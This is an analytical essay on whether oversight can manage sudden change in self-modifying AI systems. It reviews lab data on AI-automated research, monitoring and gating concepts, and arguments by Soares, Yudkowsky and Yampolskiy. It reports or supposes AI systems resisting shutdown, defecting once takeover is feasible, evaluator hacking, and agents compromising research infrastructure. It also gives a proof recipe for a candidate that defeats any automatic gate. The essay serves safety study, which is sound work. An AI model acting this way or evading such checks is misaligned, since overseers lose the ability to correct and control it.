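# Whether discontinuous change in self-modifying AI systems can be managed

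## Self-modification, discontinuous change and the two kinds of limit

A self-modifying AI system changes its own weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), code, tools, memory or training process, or builds its own successor. Unlike most engineered products, it may change substantially after somebody last inspected it. The question is whether the people who oversee it can still manage a large change that comes in one step, or faster than anyone can respond.

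Some writers think discontinuous change in self-modifying AI systems can't be managed, however closely people watch, because the difficulty lies in the change itself. Others expect change to be gradual enough to correct, or think that developers can restrict self-modification to steps they can check, or that institutions can decide whether and how fast it happens. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since "self-improvement", "discontinuous" and "managed" each have several meanings, and a claim can be true under one meaning but false under another.

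### Forms of self-modification

The mildest form of self-modification involves an agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. It may rewrite its own instructions, save notes for later sessions, or write a small program and add it to its toolkit, while its weights stay the same. The changes are text and code, so anyone with access to the files can read and delete them, but one altered sentence in the instructions may affect thousands of later tasks in ways a reader would not guess.

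Retraining is a deeper form of self-modification, in which a model generates training examples or grades its own answers, and a training run adjusts its weights on the results. The run makes small shifts in billions of numbers, and developers mostly find out what these did by testing the new model. In an interview for The Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, raises a looser version of this, in which systems change their own weights based on what other systems send them. Tests of a single model before release would not easily catch the effects.

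In the broadest form of self-modification, a laboratory's current models work alongside human staff to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next model, but no single program rewrites itself. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a process spread over many specialised tools, which automate routine tasks and make new ones tractable. It contrasts this with the older picture of one entity that modifies itself into superintelligence.

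Recursive self-improvement is narrower than self-modification because it requires each version to be better at producing the next. An agent that saves a note about a customer's address has modified itself, but the note doesn't make it better at producing its next version. Even with that requirement, definitions differ in how much autonomy they include. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires only that a system improve its own architecture, training or code and then use the improved version to make further improvements. By that definition, the institute sees recursive self-improvement emerging in AI companies now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says of that definition that "we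 are not there yet".

### From Good's argument to the present use

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make."

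Good's argument leaves the size of the steps open. Each improvement might be harder to make than the last, so that intelligence keeps rising but by less each time. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of later formulations, including several attempts to fill this gap. In 2010, for instance, the philosopher David Chalmers stated a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Much of the dispute about speed is still over whether anything like this is true.

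Descriptions of what does the improving have also changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2007 of a "seed AI", a single system built to understand and modify itself. By 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was distinguishing a "maximalist" sense, in which an AI system autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in today's AI-assisted research, while others see only people using tools.

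### How far AI contributed to building AI in late 2026

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure only quantity.

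Writing code on request is also the easier part of research to hand over. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

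The models seem to lag at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude compare their suggestions with what the researcher actually did. The best model of April 2026 had its suggestion judged better 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The lower figure is probably the better guide to whether the models could replace a good researcher's judgement.

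OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour at another company. By its own measurements, OpenAI had by September 2026 built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

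The closest thing to an outside check on these companies' accounts of themselves is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for the assessment. Its central estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

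Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement, saying that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, finds that no disclosed system in the industry sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Such systems could exist undisclosed, since the paper also finds that laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated.

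### Monitoring, gates, margins and delays

Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour, internals or capabilities to decide whether to intervene. Like a smoke alarm, it is useful only if someone responds.

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification before it takes effect, much as an electrical inspector approves new wiring before anyone switches on the power. A sound gate never accepts a bad modification, and a complete gate never rejects a good one. Either property is easy to get alone. For example, a gate that rejects every modification is sound, but it also blocks the good ones.

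Laboratories already run rough gates. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they merge. The company estimated from past records that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which makes the gate useful but far from sound.

Verification means proving that a modification has a stated property, as opposed to estimating from samples whether it does. An electrical inspector who tests a sample of sockets is estimating, while one who shows from the circuit diagram that no permitted load can overheat the wires is verifying. Drift, the gradual loss of a safety property over many accepted modifications, can get past even a careful gate. For example, a house can gain one approved extension a year until the old main cable carries more current than it should.

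The safety margin is the factor by which capability can grow between the first reliable warning and the point where correction no longer works. For example, if a smoke alarm sounds when a fire is the size of a dinner plate, and the kitchen extinguisher can put out a fire up to eight times that size, the margin is eight. The response delay is the time needed to detect a change, decide what to do and act.

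For anything that grows by steady doubling, the margin converts into time:

time available = doubling time × log₂(safety margin)

A margin of eight allows three doublings. If the fire doubles every 30 seconds, the household has 90 seconds, so a response delay of one minute is short enough. If the fire doubles every 15 seconds, the household has only 45 seconds and arrives too late, even with the same alarm and extinguisher.

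In a laboratory, people may not even agree on whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

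### Three senses of "discontinuous"

A test score can jump while the ability behind it grows smoothly. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model passes only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it passes about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). At 95% per step, it passes about 60% of the time, which would look like a leap to someone who saw only the pass rate.

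Scores can also exaggerate change because of their units. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, models rewrite the code that trains a small AI model so that it runs faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that it does not represent a real-world training speedup. But a jump in a score can still indicate danger. If a cyberattack needs ten correct steps in a row, the risk to its victims depends on how often all ten succeed, which is what the pass rate measures.

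A jump in the underlying ability occurs when one modification gives the system a capability far beyond its predecessor's. The jump shows up on every reasonable measure, however fine. A new architecture might cause such a jump. Anthropic counts the Transformer, the design behind current language models, among the few "eureka" moments in recent AI, and says that such ideas arrive years apart, with incremental work in between. Nobody knows whether automated researchers would shorten the intervals.

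Change can also be smooth and still outrun the response to it, like the fire that doubles every 15 seconds. In a well-known 2018 definition quoted by Cunningham, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. A smooth curve can therefore count as fast. Sarma and colleagues mean this kind of change when they warn that gains could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them. Much of the work on the pace of AI progress also concerns this kind of change. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics.

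For the purposes of control, a change is discontinuous if it exceeds the safety margin in a single step or happens faster than anyone can respond. A large enough jump in ability qualifies, as does a smooth rise that is fast enough, but a jump in a score does not qualify by itself.

### The perfect-observation test

A limit on safety is monitoring-based if better or faster observation would remove the problem, and structural if the problem would remain even if people could observe the system's present state perfectly. Perfect observation here covers every weight, every line of code, everything the system is doing and everything it can currently do.

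Suppose a firm's purchasing agent edits its own tools overnight, and staff read one edit in a hundred. On a Monday the agent writes a tool that bypasses its spending cap, and the first payment through that tool goes out on Friday, before anyone has noticed. With perfect observation, staff would have seen the edit on Monday and had four days to delete it. The limit here is monitoring-based, so the firm should read more of the edits.

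In a hypothetical laboratory, a model proposes a new method for training its successor. Staff can inspect the current model completely and read every line of the proposal, but neither they nor the model can predict how capable the successor will be without training it. The training run takes one night, and the successor's capabilities exceed the safety margin. This limit is structural, because better instruments for inspecting the current model would not have helped.

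In this test, "observe" means knowing the present state, but not everything that will follow from it. Without this restriction the test would be empty, because an observer who could foresee every consequence would face neither kind of limit.

A delay can be either a monitoring-based or a structural limit, depending on how long each step of the response takes and how soon the change becomes impossible to correct. Suppose a company needs ten days to respond to a change: six to notice it, three to decide and one to act. Perfect observation would cut this to four days. If the change becomes impossible to correct after five days, the limit is monitoring-based. If it becomes impossible to correct after three, the limit is structural, and the company would have to decide faster, slow the change down or require permission before the change goes ahead.

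A structural limit means that watching more closely will not be enough, though something else might still work. Those who argue that discontinuity defeats oversight need to rule out that possibility to reach their strongest conclusion, but the perfect-observation test can show only that closer watching is not enough.

### What "managed" can mean

The strictest way to manage a discontinuous change is to prevent it by not making the modification. Developers might instead make the change gradual, by dividing a large step into smaller ones or slowing the whole process, so that each change stays within the safety margin and leaves time to respond. They might also use a gate, a check that the change must pass before it goes ahead. For a large step such as a training run, the developer could support the decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system or the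 run is acceptably safe.

Containment allows the change to happen and limits what it can affect. The laboratory in the invented case could train and test the successor on machines with no outside connection, but the tests would have to work on a system more capable than any the staff had handled before. Containment can also come late. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions.

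Reversal means going back to the earlier state. For the system itself, this can be as simple as loading last month's weights, if somebody kept them and still controls the machines. Effects outside the system are harder to undo, and a copy of the new weights that is already on outside machines may be impossible to recall. Zittrain thinks that there might be mechanisms for reversing course even after AI systems learn to improve themselves, but that people might be unwilling to use them because cheap superintelligence would offer advances they would find hard to give up.

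## The argument that better monitoring would not help

The best-known defenders of the claim that discontinuity defeats oversight each argue for part of it. Put together, their texts yield five premises, though the selection and numbering here are not theirs:

1. A self-modification can exceed the safety margin before anyone responds.
2. Evidence from before the change does not show how the system will behave after it.
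3. No advance check reliably separates safe modifications from unsafe ones while letting improvement go on.
4. Nobody can undo the change.
5. Somebody will make changes of this kind.

If the first four premises are true, better monitoring would not help. An earlier alarm helps only if staff can still respond or can undo the change afterwards. Closer inspection of the present system helps only if it shows how the next version will behave or lets a gate identify unsafe modifications. The fifth premise turns this limit on monitoring into a prediction. Someone who accepts the other four but rejects the fifth could conclude that people should not make the change.

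The premise about advance checks rests largely on theorems about what any such check can decide, while the other premises rest on arguments about how minds change as they become more capable.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, predicted a "sharp left turn" in AI development. He expects that one team's system will at some point start to work well far outside the situations in its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He also expects that its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intend, will not extend to those new situations, and that behaviour that looked safe in training will prove shallow.

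Soares bases his explanation on a difference between abilities and goals. Many different training tasks reward the same habits of accurate reasoning because the same logic underlies them all. He compares good reasoning to an "attractor well", a hollow that systems slide into from many starting points. But good reasoning can serve almost any goal, and he sees no comparable pull towards the goal the developers intended. He also argues that a system that reasons well will recognise that a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is. This reasoning then works against any training to accept shutdown.

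Soares imagines a team that trains a system in video games and simulated environments. The team teaches it to let certain characters remove it from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, and to give correct answers to moral questions. Every test goes well, so the team decides that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities generalise. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it learned to in training, but its training to accept shutdown stops working. Monitors might have found nothing wrong beforehand, because the system need not have been hiding a plan to resist; it only later became able to work out a reason to resist. By the perfect-observation test, that would be a structural limit.

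Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this produced appetites for food and sex. When people became able to reason about reproduction in the abstract, they did not adopt it as their overriding goal, and they invented condoms. They also broke sharply with the trend for other animals in measures such as flying speed, altitude and the weight they could carry.

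Human evolution is a single case, and natural selection had no foresight. Soares grants that people who can foresee the problem and adjust their training methods have a better chance. When critics doubt that the turn would be sudden, he points to human evolution, then says he is summarising his position rather than arguing for it. His account therefore does more to explain why alignment might fail to generalise than to show that abilities would increase suddenly rather than gradually.

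He treats recursive self-improvement as only one route to the turn, and points out that humans surpassed other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains. If he is right, limits on self-modification would block only that route.

Soares answers the charge that no evidence could count against his prediction by saying that good answers to moral questions were never evidence either way. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might some advances in capability without a sharp turn, though he cannot say in advance which ones. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. The prediction is therefore hard to test on present systems, though it may still be true.

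### Having to succeed at the first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a related argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The most careful version of the point is in an online supplement, which a reader reproduced in the discussion of a critical review, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

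The supplement divides AI development into "Before" and "After". Before, AI systems cannot kill everyone or successfully resist correction, so people can learn from failures. After, the systems could do either if they preferred to. Developers have to align the systems Before, and the alignment has to hold After, when a failed test may leave nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. If Bob first served as mock dictator of a town and didn't abuse his power, that would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. In the town, his neighbours are watching and can throw him out, whereas a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament.

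Self-modification adds to the difficulty. If an AI system builds smarter successors, the successors' internals will probably differ from those researchers studied, so researchers would need an untested theory of how minds change to apply what they learned from the earlier system. They could instead try to make the present system believe that it has a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this test might be informative with a good enough theory of cognition, but the theory would have to predict whether a staged opportunity has the same effect as a real one.

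Gradual progress does not remove this problem because, as a commenter in the same discussion noted, moving continuously from Before to After still requires generalising from one to the other. The argument therefore depends on a change in what the system can get away with, but not necessarily on a jump in its abilities.

The best short reply in the discussion is that two situations can differ in one respect and still be alike in the respects that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Defenders of the book answer that the relevant respect here is incentives, because a system confident of winning has a reason to defect that a weaker system lacks. This is a good reason to distrust the test if the system already has goals that its developers would reject, but it does not show that training will produce such goals.

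Some evidence might also come early. A system with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful systems to arrive later and thought this was its best opportunity. Each version in a chain of self-built successors might face that choice. A failed attempt would warn people, though it would not show how a later system would behave when it was almost sure to succeed.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one, which nobody can see, explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest that this is the right picture. It expects increasingly large failures to be visible well before one could kill everyone, which is part of the case that change will be gradual. But the lower rungs of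 such a ladder would feel as solid as those of an ordinary one, so a good record so far cannot show which ladder we are on.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first-attempt argument doesn't resolve any of these, because it explains why a mistake could be final but not how likely one is.

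### Unmonitorability and AI monitors

Yampolskiy (2022) goes further in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI at all. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself, because a solution there would also cover the easier ones. He says that people may get several attempts at the easier cases but only one at the hardest, and that technological progress will eventually force them to face it. At the other extreme, a fixed tic-tac-toe program is simple enough for people to verify from its source code.

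Part of Yampolskiy's case is about the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but he finds no rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable even in principle. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. The lack of a solution so far does not prove that every design would fail.

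Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends on a demanding standard. He thinks AI can be made safer but not 100% safe, and that this is not enough when extinction is at stake. Soares calls the pursuit of provable guarantees "silly" and would describe a system as safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A proof that perfect control is impossible would therefore settle the question for Yampolskiy but hardly change Soares's view, although both expect disaster on the present course.

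In later work, Yampolskiy applies the argument to monitoring. He calls advanced AI systems "unmonitorable", meaning that nobody can watch them accurately enough to predict some of their abilities before they appear. People can still log what a system does and notice odd behaviour. But the claim applies directly to self-modification, where the dangerous ability may belong to a version that does not exist yet.

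He has also considered using AI systems as the monitors. They might look for anomalies, compare several copies of the same system, or act as gatekeepers for its inputs and outputs. He worries that a monitor may need to be more capable than the system it watches, in which case people would have to control the monitor too. Monitors and the systems they watch could also push each other to become more capable.

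Supporters of AI monitors reply that much of the difficulty comes from human limits. An AI monitor can read records about as fast as another system produces them, and thousands of copies can run continuously. It might detect a new ability within moments, when people would take days or months to spot it. Each monitor doesn't have to be smarter than the system it watches, because many monitors can look for different signs of trouble.

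Adding monitors helps more when their errors differ. Suppose five monitors each catch half of all bad modifications. If their errors are independent, only about 3% of bad modifications get past all five. If all five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, half still get through, however many more copies the developer adds.

Even a perfect set of monitors could not detect an ability before it existed. They could only look for precursors and forecast what would follow, and the value of such forecasts depends on how regular progress is. AI monitors can work faster than humans, but they too can detect an ability only once it exists. They help most when the damage takes longer than the detection, as it would if a system needed several days to misuse a new ability.

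A still broader argument is that control may be unsolvable for any controller, human or artificial. Controlling a system means sensing its state, modelling it, predicting its effects, comparing them with the desired effects and correcting the difference, and each step loses information. The effects of a large AI system spread through the whole physical world, and a controller with a finite number of parts can track only a small share of them. If the system keeps modifying and reproducing its components, the variants that spread best will accumulate, including those that spread through side effects nobody chose or noticed.

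On this view, the search for safe AI could resemble the search for a perpetual motion machine, which could never have succeeded, however long people tried. The comparison shows only that effort does not guarantee a solution. Perpetual motion contradicts known physical laws, but nobody has derived a similar contradiction from agreed definitions of "control", "general AI" and "safe".

Some control is possible without complete information. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without tracking the movement of the air. Supporters of alignment also argue that a sufficiently capable and well-aligned system would notice harmful variants and act against them. General limits on information do not settle the main question, which is whether people can achieve as much control as they need.

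### When a faster response helps

The value of faster monitors is easiest to see with numbers. Turned round, the formula from the fire example gives the margin that correction needs when capability doubles every T months and the response delay is D months:

safety margin > 2^(D/T)

With a six-month delay, the margin must exceed about 2.8 if capability doubles every four months, and 64 if it doubles every month. An abrupt jump in capability multiplies the required margin further. The last column below assumes that capability jumps tenfold at the time of the warning and then doubles every four months.

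| Response delay | Margin needed, doubling every 4 months | Margin needed, doubling every month | Margin needed, tenfold step first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 64 | 28 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 8 | 17 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose the true margin is 8. With monthly doubling, a laboratory that cuts its response delay from six months to one reduces the growth during that delay from 64-fold to twofold, which is comfortably within the margin. After a tenfold step, however, even an instant response comes too late, because the system has already passed the point where correction works.

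This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that capability doubles steadily and can be measured on a single scale, so that "tenfold" means something. Nobody knows the real margin, and it probably differs between, say, writing software and hacking into networks. But the calculation does help separate two versions of the premise about speed: that smooth growth will outrun the response, and that one step may exceed the whole margin. Better monitoring can weaken only the first, because detection is part of the delay.

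### How oversight itself might collapse

The timing example treats the strength of oversight as fixed. In *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, an unreviewed preprint from November, Li and Lu (2026) instead model oversight as changing over time, with its own dynamics. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions alters the number or stability of a system's steady states. They describe one bifurcation for capability and another for oversight, and conclude that making a system more capable does not make it more controllable.

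In the model, existing capability helps produce more capability. Capability settles at zero when this feedback is below a critical strength. Above that strength, zero becomes unstable and a positive steady level appears. In the version of the model where many channels each contribute to capability, that level starts near zero and rises smoothly as the feedback strengthens. The sharper change occurs in oversight.

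Oversight has to distinguish enough kinds of behaviour to cover what the system does. Li and Lu measure this requirement in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of cases an overseer can tell apart:

required coverage = log₂(1 + scope × capability)

Scope is the size of the range of tasks, and capability runs from 0 to 1. With a scope of 1,023, the requirement is 10 bits at full capability and about 9 at half. The formula caps the requirement for any fixed scope, so Li and Lu conclude that the cost of oversight has a ceiling set by how widely people deploy a system. But they acknowledge that measured audit costs rise faster than a logarithm, so their formula will underestimate the cost at large scope.

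Their equation follows the gap between the coverage overseers have and the coverage they need. Written for coverage alone, it becomes:

change in coverage = investment − (ordinary decay + erosion) × coverage

Oversight holds only while investment exceeds the ordinary decay of the required coverage plus the growth of the requirement. Ordinary decay includes staff turnover, drifting standards and replacement of the model under inspection. Once coverage falls below the requirement, erosion also begins, and the oversight apparatus itself becomes less effective. For example, inspectors who can no longer follow the work might start approving it by default.

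Suppose a system requires 10 bits of coverage, which ordinarily decays by 10% a year, and erosion adds another 20 percentage points when coverage is below the requirement. Overseers must invest at least 1 bit a year to maintain 10 bits. If they invest 2 bits a year, coverage that meets the requirement settles at 20 bits, but coverage that has fallen below it settles at only about 6.7. To recover, they would need to invest more than 3 bits a year.

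This dependence on history is called hysteresis. A system with hysteresis can settle in different states under the same conditions, depending on how it got there. In the example, oversight can be either healthy or collapsed at any investment between 1 and 3 bits a year. This kind of hysteresis occurs only if erosion is strong enough. Li and Lu put the threshold at roughly four times the rate of ordinary decay, multiplied by the width of the band over which erosion sets in, as a fraction of the requirement. If that band is one-tenth as wide as the requirement, the threshold in the example is about 4% a year, well below the assumed 20%.

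The model also shows why an abrupt change could do more harm than a gradual one of the same size. Suppose overseers have 6 bits of coverage, need 5, and invest 2 bits a year. If the requirement rises evenly to 10 bits over five years, their coverage stays ahead of it and reaches about 11.5. If it rises to 10 overnight, they are 4 bits short, erosion begins, and coverage never exceeds about 6.7 without extra investment. Investing 2 bits a year would have been enough for the new system in the long run, but it cannot make up the early shortfall.

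This only partly supports the claim that better monitoring would not help. In the example, 4 more bits of coverage before the jump would have prevented the collapse, and a larger budget afterwards could reverse it. But Li and Lu add that oversight must be independent of whatever the system is optimising, which money alone cannot ensure. Without that independence, the apparent controls may no longer belong to the people responsible for them. They argue that most mainstream alignment methods fail this condition, because they make a system more likely to obey its overseers without making the overseers independent of it.

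The evidence for the model is thin. Its key figure shows oversight failing as a small artificial system gains capacity, and Li and Lu label it "Conceptual, not empirical." They report that nobody has measured a deployed system in which capability emerges and oversight collapses at the same time, and that no claim in the paper has yet passed a test on a real system. In support of erosion, they cite a finding that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. That finding concerns models and gives little evidence about whether inspectors become less effective when they fall behind.

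The evidence that ordinary review is weak is somewhat better. In two randomised trials of scientific peer review, a single review caught roughly 21% to 30% of errors. Li and Lu calculate that, at those rates, it would take 8 to 13 independent reviews to miss no more than 5%. In a sample of 240 accepted code changes from four large open-source projects, each change had about 1.3 reviewers on average. Code differs from scientific manuscripts, and software projects have other safeguards, but few people would want to rely on such checks to catch a dangerous self-modification.

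Li and Lu also assume that a unit of investment always yields the same amount of oversight. They acknowledge that oversight might keep pace indefinitely if AI auditors became more productive as the systems they audited became more capable. They leave that question to measurements on real systems.

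## Mathematical limits on checking a self-modification in advance

Even with unlimited inspection, overseers would still have to decide which modifications to allow. They have to check a modification before it takes effect, and several theorems limit how good such a check can be. The oldest dates from the 1950s and applies to computer programs in general. Three unreviewed preprints from 2026 apply related ideas to self-modifying AI.

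### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do. Behaviour here means what a program does when it runs. An algorithm can easily check whether a program's code contains the word "delete", but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file.

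The reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for file deletion. To find out whether some program A ever stops, they could write a new program that runs A in isolation, where it can't touch any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if A stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore can't exist.

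*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applied this argument to AI safety. It describes a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then, if the calculation ends, a routine that harms people. A checker that could always tell whether a program will harm people could therefore also tell whether any calculation ends, which no checker can do. The paper concludes that nobody can strictly contain a superintelligent machine, that is, block it when it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

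### Why no automatic gate is both sound and complete

A gate for self-modification compares a candidate with the current system. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat both as programs and ask whether an automatic gate could be sound and complete at once. The gate is also a program and must always finish with an answer. Test suites, automated code reviewers and reward models (models trained to score other models' work) all fit this description.

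For simplicity, the proof uses a single task. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current program just outputs 0, so a candidate is an improvement if it scores 1.

Now suppose that someone has a gate that is sound and complete. A proposer can use the gate's own code to build a candidate that works like this:

1. It obtains a copy of its own code. A result called Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can do this.
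2. It runs the gate on the question of whether this very candidate should replace the current program.
3. If the gate's answer is "accept", the candidate outputs 0.
4. If the gate's answer is "reject", the candidate outputs 1.

The candidate does the opposite of what the gate predicts, and it always finishes because the gate does. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Either answer contradicts the assumption, so no such gate exists.

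The proof works for any task whose score depends only on behaviour, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another. The candidate is built to behave in the worse way if the gate accepts it and in the better way if the gate rejects it. The same construction defeats a gate meant to accept all safe candidates and no unsafe ones.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit recipe for building a candidate that defeats any given gate. They see this as a formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy the check instead of doing the task. They also wrote the main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so an error in the logic is unlikely. The computer check doesn't cover how well the model fits real AI systems.

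### Search, randomness and secrecy

Moser and colleagues show that no automatic search procedure can guarantee finding a good candidate whenever the list of proposals contains one, even if the procedure can read the code that generates the proposals. Developers might need only one good candidate rather than a correct verdict on every one, but this limit would still apply.

The proof uses a list with one special candidate, and every other entry is the current program. When the special candidate runs, it runs the search procedure on the list, then outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if not. The procedure therefore either picks a candidate that is not an improvement or misses the only improvement on the list.

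Randomness doesn't avoid the first theorem if the gate must always finish, even though a candidate can't do the opposite of an answer it can't predict. Suppose the gate flips coins, always finishes however they land, and is right at least two-thirds of the time on each candidate. It can then make only finitely many sequences of flips on a given candidate. An ordinary program could work through all of them, add up the probabilities of those that lead to acceptance, and accept the candidate if the total is at least a half. That program would be a sound and complete gate with no randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

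Developers could also keep the gate secret, so that a proposer cannot copy its code into a candidate. This makes an attack harder, but some candidate would still defeat the gate, so a guarantee covering every candidate would still be false. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time, because a proposer that sees which candidates the gate accepted, or reads the reviewers' comments, can learn to predict its decisions. Giving the gate a memory of earlier candidates does not help, because for each state of that memory some candidate defeats the gate.

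These theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a person. Human judgement could therefore help, but the theorems' limited scope is not evidence that people would make fewer mistakes.

### Certifying the next version

In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He describes self-modification as an operator, a rule that takes one program and returns another. Applying it repeatedly produces a sequence of versions. He allows almost any rule that a computer can carry out, provided that the new version's behavior depends only on the old version's behavior.

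His main theorem covers operators that can turn some safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes, as a technical condition, that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. Under these conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its safety status will be the same after the next step. The proof uses Rice's theorem. Keeping the same safety status at the next step is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

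Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system's next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is. If so, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could be certified to stay safe. He regards such a system as narrow AI, because he thinks a general AI keeps modifying itself without restriction.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the operator turns every program into one that can answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict the outcome perfectly. The hard part is finding out whether the current program is safe, which the conclusion assumes is already known.

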